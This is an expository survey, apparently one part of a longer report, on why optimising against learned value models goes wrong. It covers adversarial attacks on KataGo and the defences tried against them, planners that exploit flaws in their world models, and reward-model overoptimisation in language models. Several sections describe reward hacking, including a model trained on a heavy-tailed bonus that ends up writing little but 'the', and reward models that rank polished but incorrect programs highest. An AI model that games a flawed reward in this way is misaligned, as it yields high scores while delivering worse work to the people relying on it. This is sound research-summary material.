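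### What would close the gap

The most direct remedy is coverage, which means that the training data include the kinds of option selection will reach. Huang and colleagues measure it for an alternative policy by the average, over the options that policy would choose, of

C = (probability under the alternative) / (probability under the base distribution)

An alternative that always gives one answer, which the base distribution produces once in 10,000 draws, has C = 10,000. They prove that every selection method falls short of such an alternative by at least ¼ · s√C on some problems. With an error of s = 0.01, that is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. More computation cannot reduce this shortfall. The developer needs a smaller error, or data from a distribution in which good answers are more common.

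A value model with the right functional form can manage with data from a narrower range of options. Suppose the true value of spending x hours on a task is 10x − x², which peaks at 25 after five hours, and all the data come from tasks of up to two hours. The best straight line through those data is 8x + 0.67. Its average error on them is only 0.26, while the true values range from 0 to 16. An agent that uses this line and can choose up to ten hours will choose ten, expecting a value of 81 and getting 0. No amount of further data from tasks of up to two hours would change the line. A quadratic model could recover the true curve from three exact observations. Even if it estimated the x² coefficient as −0.9 instead of −1, an agent using it would choose 5.6 hours and lose only 0.3 in value compared with the best choice.

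*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same explanation for language models. If no setting of a reward model's parameters matches human judgement exactly, even unlimited data from the starting policy yield only the best approximation for that policy's answers. Once training has changed the answers, a different approximation would fit better, and training may never reach the best policy. Nobody knows the right functional form for human judgements of value, so using the right form is mainly an option in fields such as engineering, where theory supplies the equations.

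Exact checking removes the error instead of controlling it. A program that verifies formal proofs is as reliable on the strangest of a billion proofs as on a textbook one, so more searching does not make it less reliable. However, the program guarantees only what it checks. If someone has written down the wrong theorem, or a software specification that omits a requirement, the search will find answers that satisfy what they wrote, whether or not those answers meet the intended goal. A finite set of software tests gives a weaker guarantee, because a program can pass them all and fail on other inputs.

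The last remedy is to let the agent choose, measure what its choices were actually worth, and retrain the value model on the results. This adds data about the options the model scores highest, so retraining will soon correct the estimate for an overrated option that keeps ranking first. The remedy works only if mistakes can be detected and survived, and if they happen repeatedly.

Feedback doesn't reveal an error when the person giving it shares the value model's blind spot. A hiring manager who counts the new clients a salesperson brings in, but never hears about the discounts used to win them, will confirm her own error every time. The agent also never learns that it underrated an option, because it doesn't choose that option.

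*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on fixing problems as they arise, discusses the other two requirements. It gives the example of Knight Capital, which had been the largest high-frequency trader in US shares. On 1 August 2012, someone accidentally connected the real market to a component that generated random test orders. The firm fixed the fault after about 45 minutes, but by then it was ruined and never got to produce a next version, which might have been safer.

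Repetition matters because correcting one mistake helps only with others like it. In the essay's example, a self-driving car has 100 subsystems, and any six can interact to cause a new kind of failure. The essay gives a trillion possible combinations, but that figure includes the same six in different orders, and there are only about 1.2 billion distinct sets. Even with the smaller number, a thousand repairs would remove less than a millionth of the failures if they are spread evenly over the sets and have nothing in common.

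Several readers doubted that real failures look like this. One said that self-driving cars go wrong in ordinary ways, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one, and that failures aren't likely just because many are possible. Another pointed out that the big technology companies build very complex software by fixing bugs as they appear. The essay's author agreed, but answered that this software is full of bugs, and that the companies would not survive if one bug in a hundred killed somebody. The two nearly agreed that fixing bugs as they appear works wherever it can bring failures down to a tolerable rate, and that the tolerable rate varies greatly between fields.

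## Tests in games and simulated control

Board games are among the easiest settings in which to fix mistakes as they appear. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, record who won each one and retrain its value model on the results, and no mistake can lose it more than one game.

Go has other advantages. The rules are exact, so the program can compute what any move does to the board instead of having to learn it. Every game ends in a definite win or loss, so no estimate can be off by more than the difference between them. The program can restart freely from any position. Because it plays against itself, it also trains on the positions its own search reaches, which gives it unusually good coverage. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) add in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an opponent can only choose from a limited set of legal moves, and that playing well and being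 hard to exploit need not conflict in such a game. Game theorists have proved that an idealised form of self-play converges to a strategy no opponent can exploit.

### How an AlphaZero-type program picks a move

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play, and most strong Go programs now follow its design. AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the player's chance of winning. That estimate is U, and V is the player's real chance of winning from that position.

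KataGo, the strongest public Go program when researchers began attacking it, works in this way. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe its search. The program builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position per visit. Each visit starts at the current position and moves down the tree, always taking the move c with the highest value of

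Ū(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

Here Ū(c) is the average estimate over the positions the program has examined after move c, and P(c) is the network's probability for that move. N is the number of positions in the tree from this point on, n(c) is the number of those that follow c, and α sets how much the program explores. On the opponent's turns, the program subtracts the second term and takes the move with the lowest result. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network estimates its value, and the program includes that estimate in the average for each move that led there.

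Suppose N is 101 and α is 1. Move A has an average of 0.60, a probability of 0.5 and 80 visits, so its total is 0.60 + 0.06 = 0.66. Move B has an average of 0.55, a probability of 0.1 and only 5 visits, so its total is 0.55 + 0.17 = 0.72, and the program examines B next. When its visits run out, the program usually plays the move it visited most. During training, the network learns to predict both which move the search will pick and who will win the game.

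This search can correct many errors in the network's value estimates. If the network overrates one position but evaluates the following ones accurately, each further visit reduces the error in the average. If the game ends within the tree, the program uses the real result instead of an estimate. But if the network overrates a position and nearly everything that follows it for many moves, the average stays too high no matter how many of those positions the program examines.

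### An attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying the last empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

Wang and colleagues trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. An adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. When it looked ahead, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies.

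The first adversary used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It claimed one corner and left a few stones scattered through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the scoring rules KataGo was set to use, the scattered stones cancelled its territory and the adversary won. After its last move before passing, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%, but its actual chance was 1.2%.

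The adversary's own value model estimated its chance of winning these games at 98.6%, and its actual win rate was 98.8%. A network can therefore learn to judge such positions, and Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo failed because the positions were very different from those in its self-play games. This attack never worked when KataGo used at least 32 visits per move, which is a small amount of search.

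Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against passing early and trained a second adversary against this version, using just under 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it, even with the new rule switched off.

This adversary first places a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with a closed loop of its own stones, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo could save the loop with a move that even someone who had played for a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere and loses the whole loop. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

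The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. It played more than 2,300 public games on an online Go server and ranked at about the level of a novice.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that programs like it struggle to evaluate looped groups, which are very rare in normal play. To test this, Wang and colleagues took positions containing a loop and broke the loop by changing or moving one or two stones. These edits kept the best move and the leading player the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently.

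Kellin Pelrine, an amateur according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), beat KataGo in 2022. Wang and colleagues report that the Go expert on their team learned the attack from the adversary's game records and used it without computer help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else, and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used the attack against several other top Go programs. The automated adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

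### What more search did and did not fix

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the improvement was slow.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

These win rates don't show whether the extra search improved KataGo's judgement, because the extra search might only have made KataGo less likely to form loops. The team's expert therefore took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000.

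Those games came from an early version of the adversary, which had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits. The final version trained against up to 131,072 visits and set its traps further ahead. When it beat KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to win came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

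Unlimited search would remove every error, because the program could follow each line of play to the end of the game. In practice, search corrects an error only if it extends far enough to reach positions that the program's network evaluates correctly. The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the number of moves searched ahead, so an adversary can offset a large increase in search by setting its trap a few moves earlier.

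### Three defences

Wu began training KataGo on looped groups in December 2022. About 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions that Wu and others had collected, and this share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing looped groups. Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions that had received more than twice as much of this training.

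They also tested their own defence, which consisted of nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until KataGo stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. During its training, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The final version lost a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against.

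For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large loops. They chose the transformer because it can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program is just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, according to an estimate on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

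New adversaries beat all three defences. The table gives their win rates, including the 27% that *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports for the December 2023 version with more search.

| Defended program | Adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | New loop attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Same loop attack | 65,536 | 27% |
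| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Larger loops | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final adversary from the contest | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original adversary, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

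The "gift" attack was the only attack in the table that did not use a loop. KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The mistake is surprising because the input to KataGo's network includes the moves that this rule forbids.

The defences had some effect. The separately trained adversary was very successful at 512 visits but almost useless at 4,096, and when KataGo trained against a particular attack, it usually learned to beat that attack. But a program trained on some loops still misjudged others that differed in size and in the stones inside them, differences that hardly matter to a human defender. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. Most of the computing power would go into producing the collection, since in the nine-round contest finding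 attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

### Does the failure need an opponent?

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had practised with it before anyone is known to have exploited a loop of stones against it. One can therefore reply that its estimates are accurate for the extreme options its own search finds and fail only when an opponent deliberately leads it into trouble.

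For Go, this reply is largely right. If KataGo's choices had often led to losses its network failed to foresee, self-play would have shown the error and training would have reduced it. The network's errors about loops probably went uncorrected because both players in self-play use the same network, so neither rates a loop as worth attacking. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that self-play is the cause, since playing only against an identical opponent may discourage exploration.

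KataGo's own choices contribute to its defeats. Partway through training, the adversary's win rate against an early, weaker version of KataGo began to fall, even as it consistently beat later versions. The early version made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of these happened to save its stones, but the expert on Wang's team found no sign that it understood the danger. The stronger versions made unnecessary defensive moves less often because other moves gained more points.

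Researchers can also find weak points without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for game situations an agent handles badly and works with any kind of agent. But MADRID is still a deliberate search for errors. The reply fails more clearly when an agent plans with a learned world model, because the agent's own planner can find the errors while looking for a good plan.

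### Errors that build up over a long plan

A robot has no exact rules for computing what its actions will do, so it has to learn a world model that predicts their effects. Its planner runs many candidate plans through this model and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can push through a wall, a plan that does so may look like the shortest route.

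The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Suppose a plan has 25 steps with ten possible actions at each, all equally good, and the model's error for each action independently follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors in a random plan mostly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of only 5. But a planner that picks the action with the highest estimate at every step picks the most overrated one each time. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54, so the planner overrates its chosen plan by about 38 points on average. Doubling the plan's length doubles this overestimate but increases the typical error of a random plan by only about 40%.

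Real world models also start each prediction from the state they predicted last, so an early mistake can lead to situations where their later predictions are worse.

Reinforcement learning researchers met a similar build-up decades ago in Q-learning. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, a Q-learning agent moves its estimate towards

U(s, a) = r + γ · max U(s′, a′)

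The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′, and the discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. Because of the optimizer's curse, this maximum is too high on average. The overestimate becomes part of U(s, a), and when the agent updates its estimate for the state before s, it passes the overestimate on and adds a new one.

Suppose each state has ten equally good actions, and each update adds an independent error, spread evenly between −1 and 1, to each action's estimated value. The highest of the ten errors averages 9/11, or 0.82. If b is the average overestimate once it has settled and γ is the discount factor, b = γ(b + 0.82), which gives b = 0.82γ/(1 − γ). The overestimate is 7.4 for γ = 0.9 and 81 for γ = 0.99, although no single error is larger than 1.

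Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described this overestimation in 1993. An overestimate that is the same for every action does no harm because it leaves their ranking unchanged, but real overestimates vary between actions. In 2015, Hado van Hasselt, Arthur Guez and David Silver studied a deep Q-learning program that played Atari games. In two of the games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates rose far above its actual returns. Switching to Double Q-learning made the estimates more accurate and improved the scores. An agent that keeps playing corrects some overestimates by trying the actions and seeing what it gets, but an agent that learns only from a fixed set of recorded games can't.

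### When a world model reverses the ranking

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, ask when a wrong world model leads to a wrong choice. They compare two ways of valuing a policy, both using the same rewards. V uses what the environment really does, and U uses what the world model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies A and B such that

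V(A) > V(B) but U(B) > U(A)

Their main theorem says that a world model is exploitable whenever four conditions hold.

- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- The agent can choose some policy and also every sufficiently small change to that policy's action probabilities.
- Neither U nor V is the same for all policies.
- U and V don't rank all the policies in the same order.

The proof compares the direction in which a small change to a policy raises U fastest with the direction that raises V fastest. If these directions differ at some policy, then some small change raises U and lowers V, and the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. Otherwise, the two directions agree throughout the region of small changes. Because U and V are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, the directions must then agree everywhere. U and V would therefore rank all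 policies identically, which the fourth condition rules out.

A reversed pair exists even among policies that are arbitrarily close to the best one, and among policies that are almost deterministic. However, the theorem does not establish how large the reversal is, so A and B might differ by a millionth of a point, and the agent's top choice might still be excellent. The theorem also does not cover an agent that chooses from a short list of policies. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give an example with three policies: one that earns a reward at every step, one that never does and one that sometimes does. No error about how the environment moves between states can put these three in the wrong order.

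Their second theorem is more useful because it limits the size of the reversal. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let h = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent's choice depends on. Let δ be the largest amount of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. An earlier result by Lobel and Parr shows that for every policy, the difference between U and V is at most

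h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

A policy can earn at most h, so the table gives this limit as a percentage of h.

| Largest one-step error (δ) | h = 10 | h = 100 | h = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.3% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 0.9% | 9.0% | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 0.09% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

A simple case reaches the limit. Suppose a pump earns 1 point for each day it runs, and one of its two settings carries a 1% chance each day of breaking it for good. The world model has the settings reversed, so its prediction for any single day is off by only one percentage point. Over h = 100 days, the agent chooses the dangerous setting, expecting 100 points, and gets about 50.

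Bhamidipaty and colleagues then ignore small reversals. They count a reversal only if U prefers one policy by more than ε and V prefers the other by more than ε. No such reversal can occur if h is at most

H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

They call H the safe horizon. For ε = 1, it is 11 steps when δ is 0.01 and 101 steps when δ is 0.0001, so making the model a hundred times more accurate lets the agent safely plan only about nine times further ahead. Within the safe horizon, no policy's estimated value is off by more than ε, so the policy the agent chooses is worth at most 2ε less than the best one. The same arithmetic applied to the hiring manager, whose choice was within 4 points of the best candidate when no score was off by more than 2.

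This result requires a limit on the model's error for every action in every state, including those its training data never covered. A low average prediction error doesn't guarantee such a limit. The theorems also don't yet cover environments with continuous states or hidden information, which include most environments robots face.

### Plans that get worse with more search

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a planner's own search spoils a good plan. They used world models that other researchers had released. These models summarise a camera image as a list of numbers and predict how those numbers will change. The planner receives a picture of the goal and looks for actions whose predicted final state is closest to it.

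Tian and colleagues' main planner uses the cross-entropy method. It draws 300 random plans, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. After 30 rounds, it returns the average of that distribution as its plan. Tian and colleagues ran the plan from every round in the simulator to see whether it reached the goal. In the Wall and TwoRoom tasks, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. In the Cube task, a robot arm has to move a cube.

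On the Wall task, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted outcome kept improving. Success fell much less on the other tasks, from 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom.

| Task | Problems | Solved by the plan from at least one round | Of these, failed by the final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 148 | 122 | 64 (52%) |
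| Cube | 200 | 152 | 25 (16%) |
| TwoRoom | 200 | 165 | 12 (7%) |

The 52%, 16% and 7% are shares of the problems that the planner had solved at some point, not of all the problems. On Wall, a planner that always stopped at the right round would have solved 82% of all the problems.

The world model's predictions gave almost no sign of these failures. Wherever Tian and colleagues could compare a working plan with a later one that failed, the model rated the failed one higher. They also tried several measures of how unusual a predicted outcome is, but the best was only slightly better than guessing, since the planner had already selected plans whose predicted outcomes looked like success. On Wall, 85% of the predicted difference between two candidate plans showed up in the simulator at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20, so by then the planner was choosing mainly on the model's errors.

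The tests covered 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, and in two of those it failed on none.

The high rate on Wall also came from a mistake in that task's training data, where each unit of action moved the agent two units in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model therefore learned to underestimate movement by half, though its error on held-out data looked normal. Tian and colleagues cut the rate from 52% to 5% by correcting the positions and training the model further, without changing the planner. They didn't trace the 16% rate on Cube to any such mistake.

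### The round-trip check

To correct for the mistake without anyone having to find it, they trained a small network to infer what the agent did between two successive states. For each candidate plan, this network infers the actions from the world model's predicted states, and the planner penalises the plan if these differ from the actions in the plan. To rank highly, a plan must therefore be predicted to succeed and contain actions that fit the predicted movement.

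These world models predict one state for every five actions. Many different sequences of five actions lead to the same state, so the check compares only the sum of the five. On TwoRoom, the network recovered this sum almost perfectly but did no better on the individual actions than guessing their average.

| Task | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 39% | 76% |
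| Cube | 64% | 79% |
| TwoRoom | 77% | 81% |

The check added at most 3.1% to the planning time. It worked better than stopping the search early, even when Tian and colleagues chose the best round to stop at with hindsight. On Wall, it also worked better than penalising plans on which several world models disagreed. With a different planner and world model, it raised success on Wall from 56% to 94%.

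The check did not significantly improve results for the six combinations that rarely spoiled their own plans, and success rates fell in most of them, in one case from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first running the planner on about 50 problems to see how often it spoils a working plan. This requires a simulator or another safe way to test plans that may fail.

Feedback during a task can provide much of the check's benefit. When the agent could carry out a plan, look at the result and plan once more, it solved 88% of the Wall problems without the check and 89% with it. The standard setup for this test also stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans start to get worse. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%.

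More search can also make the check less effective. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search on Wall from 30 rounds to 60, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%. The planner optimises the combined score, so a plan can still score highest if both the world model and the checking network are wrong about it.

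## Measurements on language-model reward models

In Go the rules settle who has won, and in the planning tests a simulator showed whether each plan worked. Most requests to a language model have no such referee, so developers train a reward model, a network that reads a request and an answer and outputs a score. People compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the network until the answers they prefer tend to score higher. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

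1 / (1 + e^(−(U_A − U_B)))

A lead of one point then means that A wins 73% of comparisons, and a lead of three points means 95%.

Reward models are learned value models, and they are a good way to test accuracy at the extremes. Researchers can increase selection pressure as far as they like by having the reward model choose from more answers, which takes more computing time but harms nobody. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether the chosen answer is right, so researchers can measure its true value without relying on another opinion.

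### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true value changes as selection gets stronger in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the score from a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true value. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then selected for a smaller model's score and tracked the gold score.

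Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and let V be the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: V = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The second formula cannot hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Under the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the divergence. If the peak came at 4 nats, or about 147 answers, the score would return to its starting level at 16 nats, or about 24 million answers. For reinforcement learning, this happens at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

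Larger reward models led to higher gold scores, and the fitted constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same data was no better than training for one, but using four times as much data helped considerably. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

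Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to get the same gain, so equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimisation across the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against estimated value, though reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak gold score. Penalising divergence during training had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, but they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

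The gold model is itself a learned estimate of human judgement, so these curves show how a small reward model's scores diverge from a larger one's. The loss by human standards could be bigger or smaller. Both models could easily overrate the same answer, because they have the same architecture, and the experiment would count that answer as a success. The gold model might also give a low score to an unusual answer that people would like.

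*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern for methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It uses a different judge, measuring true value by how often GPT-4 prefers the trained model's answers. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. That quadratic is the best-of-N formula with an added constant, so these results are not enough to distinguish the two curves.

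Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the gain grew roughly in proportion to

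√(min(log M, K))

This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Its derivation starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If true values are independent and normal, and the agent knows nothing about answers outside its data, it can do no better than pick the best of those 2M, and the expected maximum grows as √(2 log 2M). Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the largest possible gain by only about 40%. Allowing a divergence much above log M adds nothing and risks overoptimisation. Real reward models do learn something about answers they have not seen, contrary to the derivation's assumption, which makes the close fit more surprising.

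### How heavy are the tails?

The fall that Gao and colleagues saw can come from heavy-tailed errors but not from independent light-tailed ones. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined the scores of two public reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (words and word fragments). Starling also scored 16,000 shorter sequences generated by the language model Llama 2 7B-chat.

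One of their tools was the Hill estimator, which measures how heavy a power-law tail is. It takes the k highest scores, divides each by the next score below them, and averages the logarithms:

H = (1/k) · Σ log(u_i / u_(k+1))

If the chance of a score above x falls as x^(−a), H is close to 1/a for any small k, so a plot of H against k levels off. With a light tail, H keeps shrinking as the threshold rises. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, for example, H is 0.17 above a threshold of 5 and 0.09 above a threshold of 10.

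For text written by Llama, H never levelled off, and Starling's highest scores became rare faster than they would under an exponential distribution. Pythia's scores for random tokens were approximately normally distributed. Starling's were harder to interpret, because H stayed near 0.20 over part of its range, as it would for a power law with an exponent of 5. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama text, since no developer would start from a model that writes random tokens.

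Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores, so a developer can add 10 to every score without changing any choice. Doing so would change the Hill estimate, H, which is a weakness the other plots do not share.

Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for scores too rare to appear in a sample of 16,000. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for text generated by Llama. Llama would generate that sequence with a probability of about e^(−1340).

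If scores had a heavy tail, a language model could reach any average score with almost no KL divergence by very rarely giving a hugely overrated answer. The search found no answer that would allow this. Giving the best sequence it found 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by 0.019. (The paper prints 0.026, which does not match its inputs.) A developer could take the best of about 1.7 million answers with the same divergence.

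Kwa and colleagues also trained Pythia 1B on a reward model's score plus a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the", using a setting meant to keep the KL divergence near a small target. At first the model wrote sensible text with a few extra uses of "the". Later it wrote little besides "the", and its score passed one billion.

Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the score U of real reward models, but the theorems concern the error X. The score can have light tails even when true value and error both have heavy tails, because the two can cancel. Kwa and colleagues consider such cancellation unusual, but it is easy to imagine. Suppose a reward model scores every fluent answer between −5 and 5, and one fluent answer in 50,000 includes a command that wipes the user's disk, with a true value of −10,000. The scores look light-tailed, although the error on that answer is about +10,000.

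Errors with light tails can also depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues think Gao and colleagues most likely saw a fall because the answers a reward model overrates most tend to have features that people dislike. They also leave open the possibility that the reward models Gao and colleagues used had heavier tails, or that a better search would find heavy tails in public models too.

### Answers that a computer can check

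In the simulations mentioned earlier, Gui and colleagues measured true value without relying on another reward model. They combined three distributions of true value, nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between score and true value. In 69 of these 162 combinations, true value peaked before N = 512 and had clearly fallen by then. In 58 it was highest at N = 512, and in the other 35 it levelled off or the result was inconclusive.

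A higher correlation delayed the fall and made it smaller. With Student-t errors of 2.5 degrees of freedom and evenly spread true values, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 options to 32 and reduced the loss at N = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true value.

In a test on real answers, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 school word problems from GSM8K. Four reward models then scored the answers. When the reward models saw both question and answer, none of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set showed a clear fall in accuracy as the number of answers (N) grew. Accuracy at N = 256 was always within 0.7 percentage points of its peak. On GSM8K it peaked at 12 to 24 answers, and drawing ten times as many brought no further improvement.

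The only clear failure in mathematics came when Gui and colleagues removed the questions. On MATH-500, the reward model Tulu-3 8B was then most accurate when choosing among 4 answers, and its accuracy was 6.0 points lower with 256. Two further tests count against the explanation that the model failed simply because it lacked the right question. When the researchers kept the usual chat format but replaced each question with "[Question omitted]", accuracy peaked at 96 answers and then fell by 0.8 points. When they paired each answer with the wrong question, it fell by 1.0 points. Neither fall was statistically significant.

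The failing test also presented each answer as if the user had written it. Tulu-3 was probably trained on little text in that format, so the change of format may have caused much of the failure. If so, a value model can become unreliable when a developer changes only the format of the options.

### Auditing the top of the ranking

To find such failures, Gui and colleagues compute what they call tail excess. For each prompt, they take the share of the highest-scoring answers that are correct and subtract the share of all answers that are correct, then average over prompts. If 20 of 32 answers to a prompt are correct but only 2 of the top 4 are, the tail excess for that prompt is 50% − 62.5%, or −12.5 points. A negative average means a top-scoring answer is, on average, less likely to be correct than a random one. Only the order of the scores matters, so rescaling them doesn't change the result.

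They applied this to the 13 reward models and five tasks mentioned earlier, using public data with answers from four language models. The tasks were mathematics, graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. Of the 65 pairs of reward model and task, six had a negative tail excess for the top four answers, all in programming.

| Reward model (programming task) | Ranking accuracy | Tail excess (points) | Best N | Loss at N = 32 (points) |
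|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Four of the six reward models ranked programs less accurately than chance, so a developer would have done best to pick an answer at random. Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. Most of these failures are therefore not cases where a score works on ordinary options but fails on extreme ones.

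Starling 7B is also the reward model whose scores for Llama's text looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. Its programming results illustrate how little light-tailed scores guarantee, since some incorrect programs reached the top of the rankings. These programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and slightly more likely to run without syntax errors, but less likely to include examples or tests.

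The result also depended on which language model wrote the programs. For Eurus, tail excess was +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. For the other five reward models in the table, tail excess also changed sign depending on the language model. A value of N that is safe for one language model may therefore be harmful for another on the same task.

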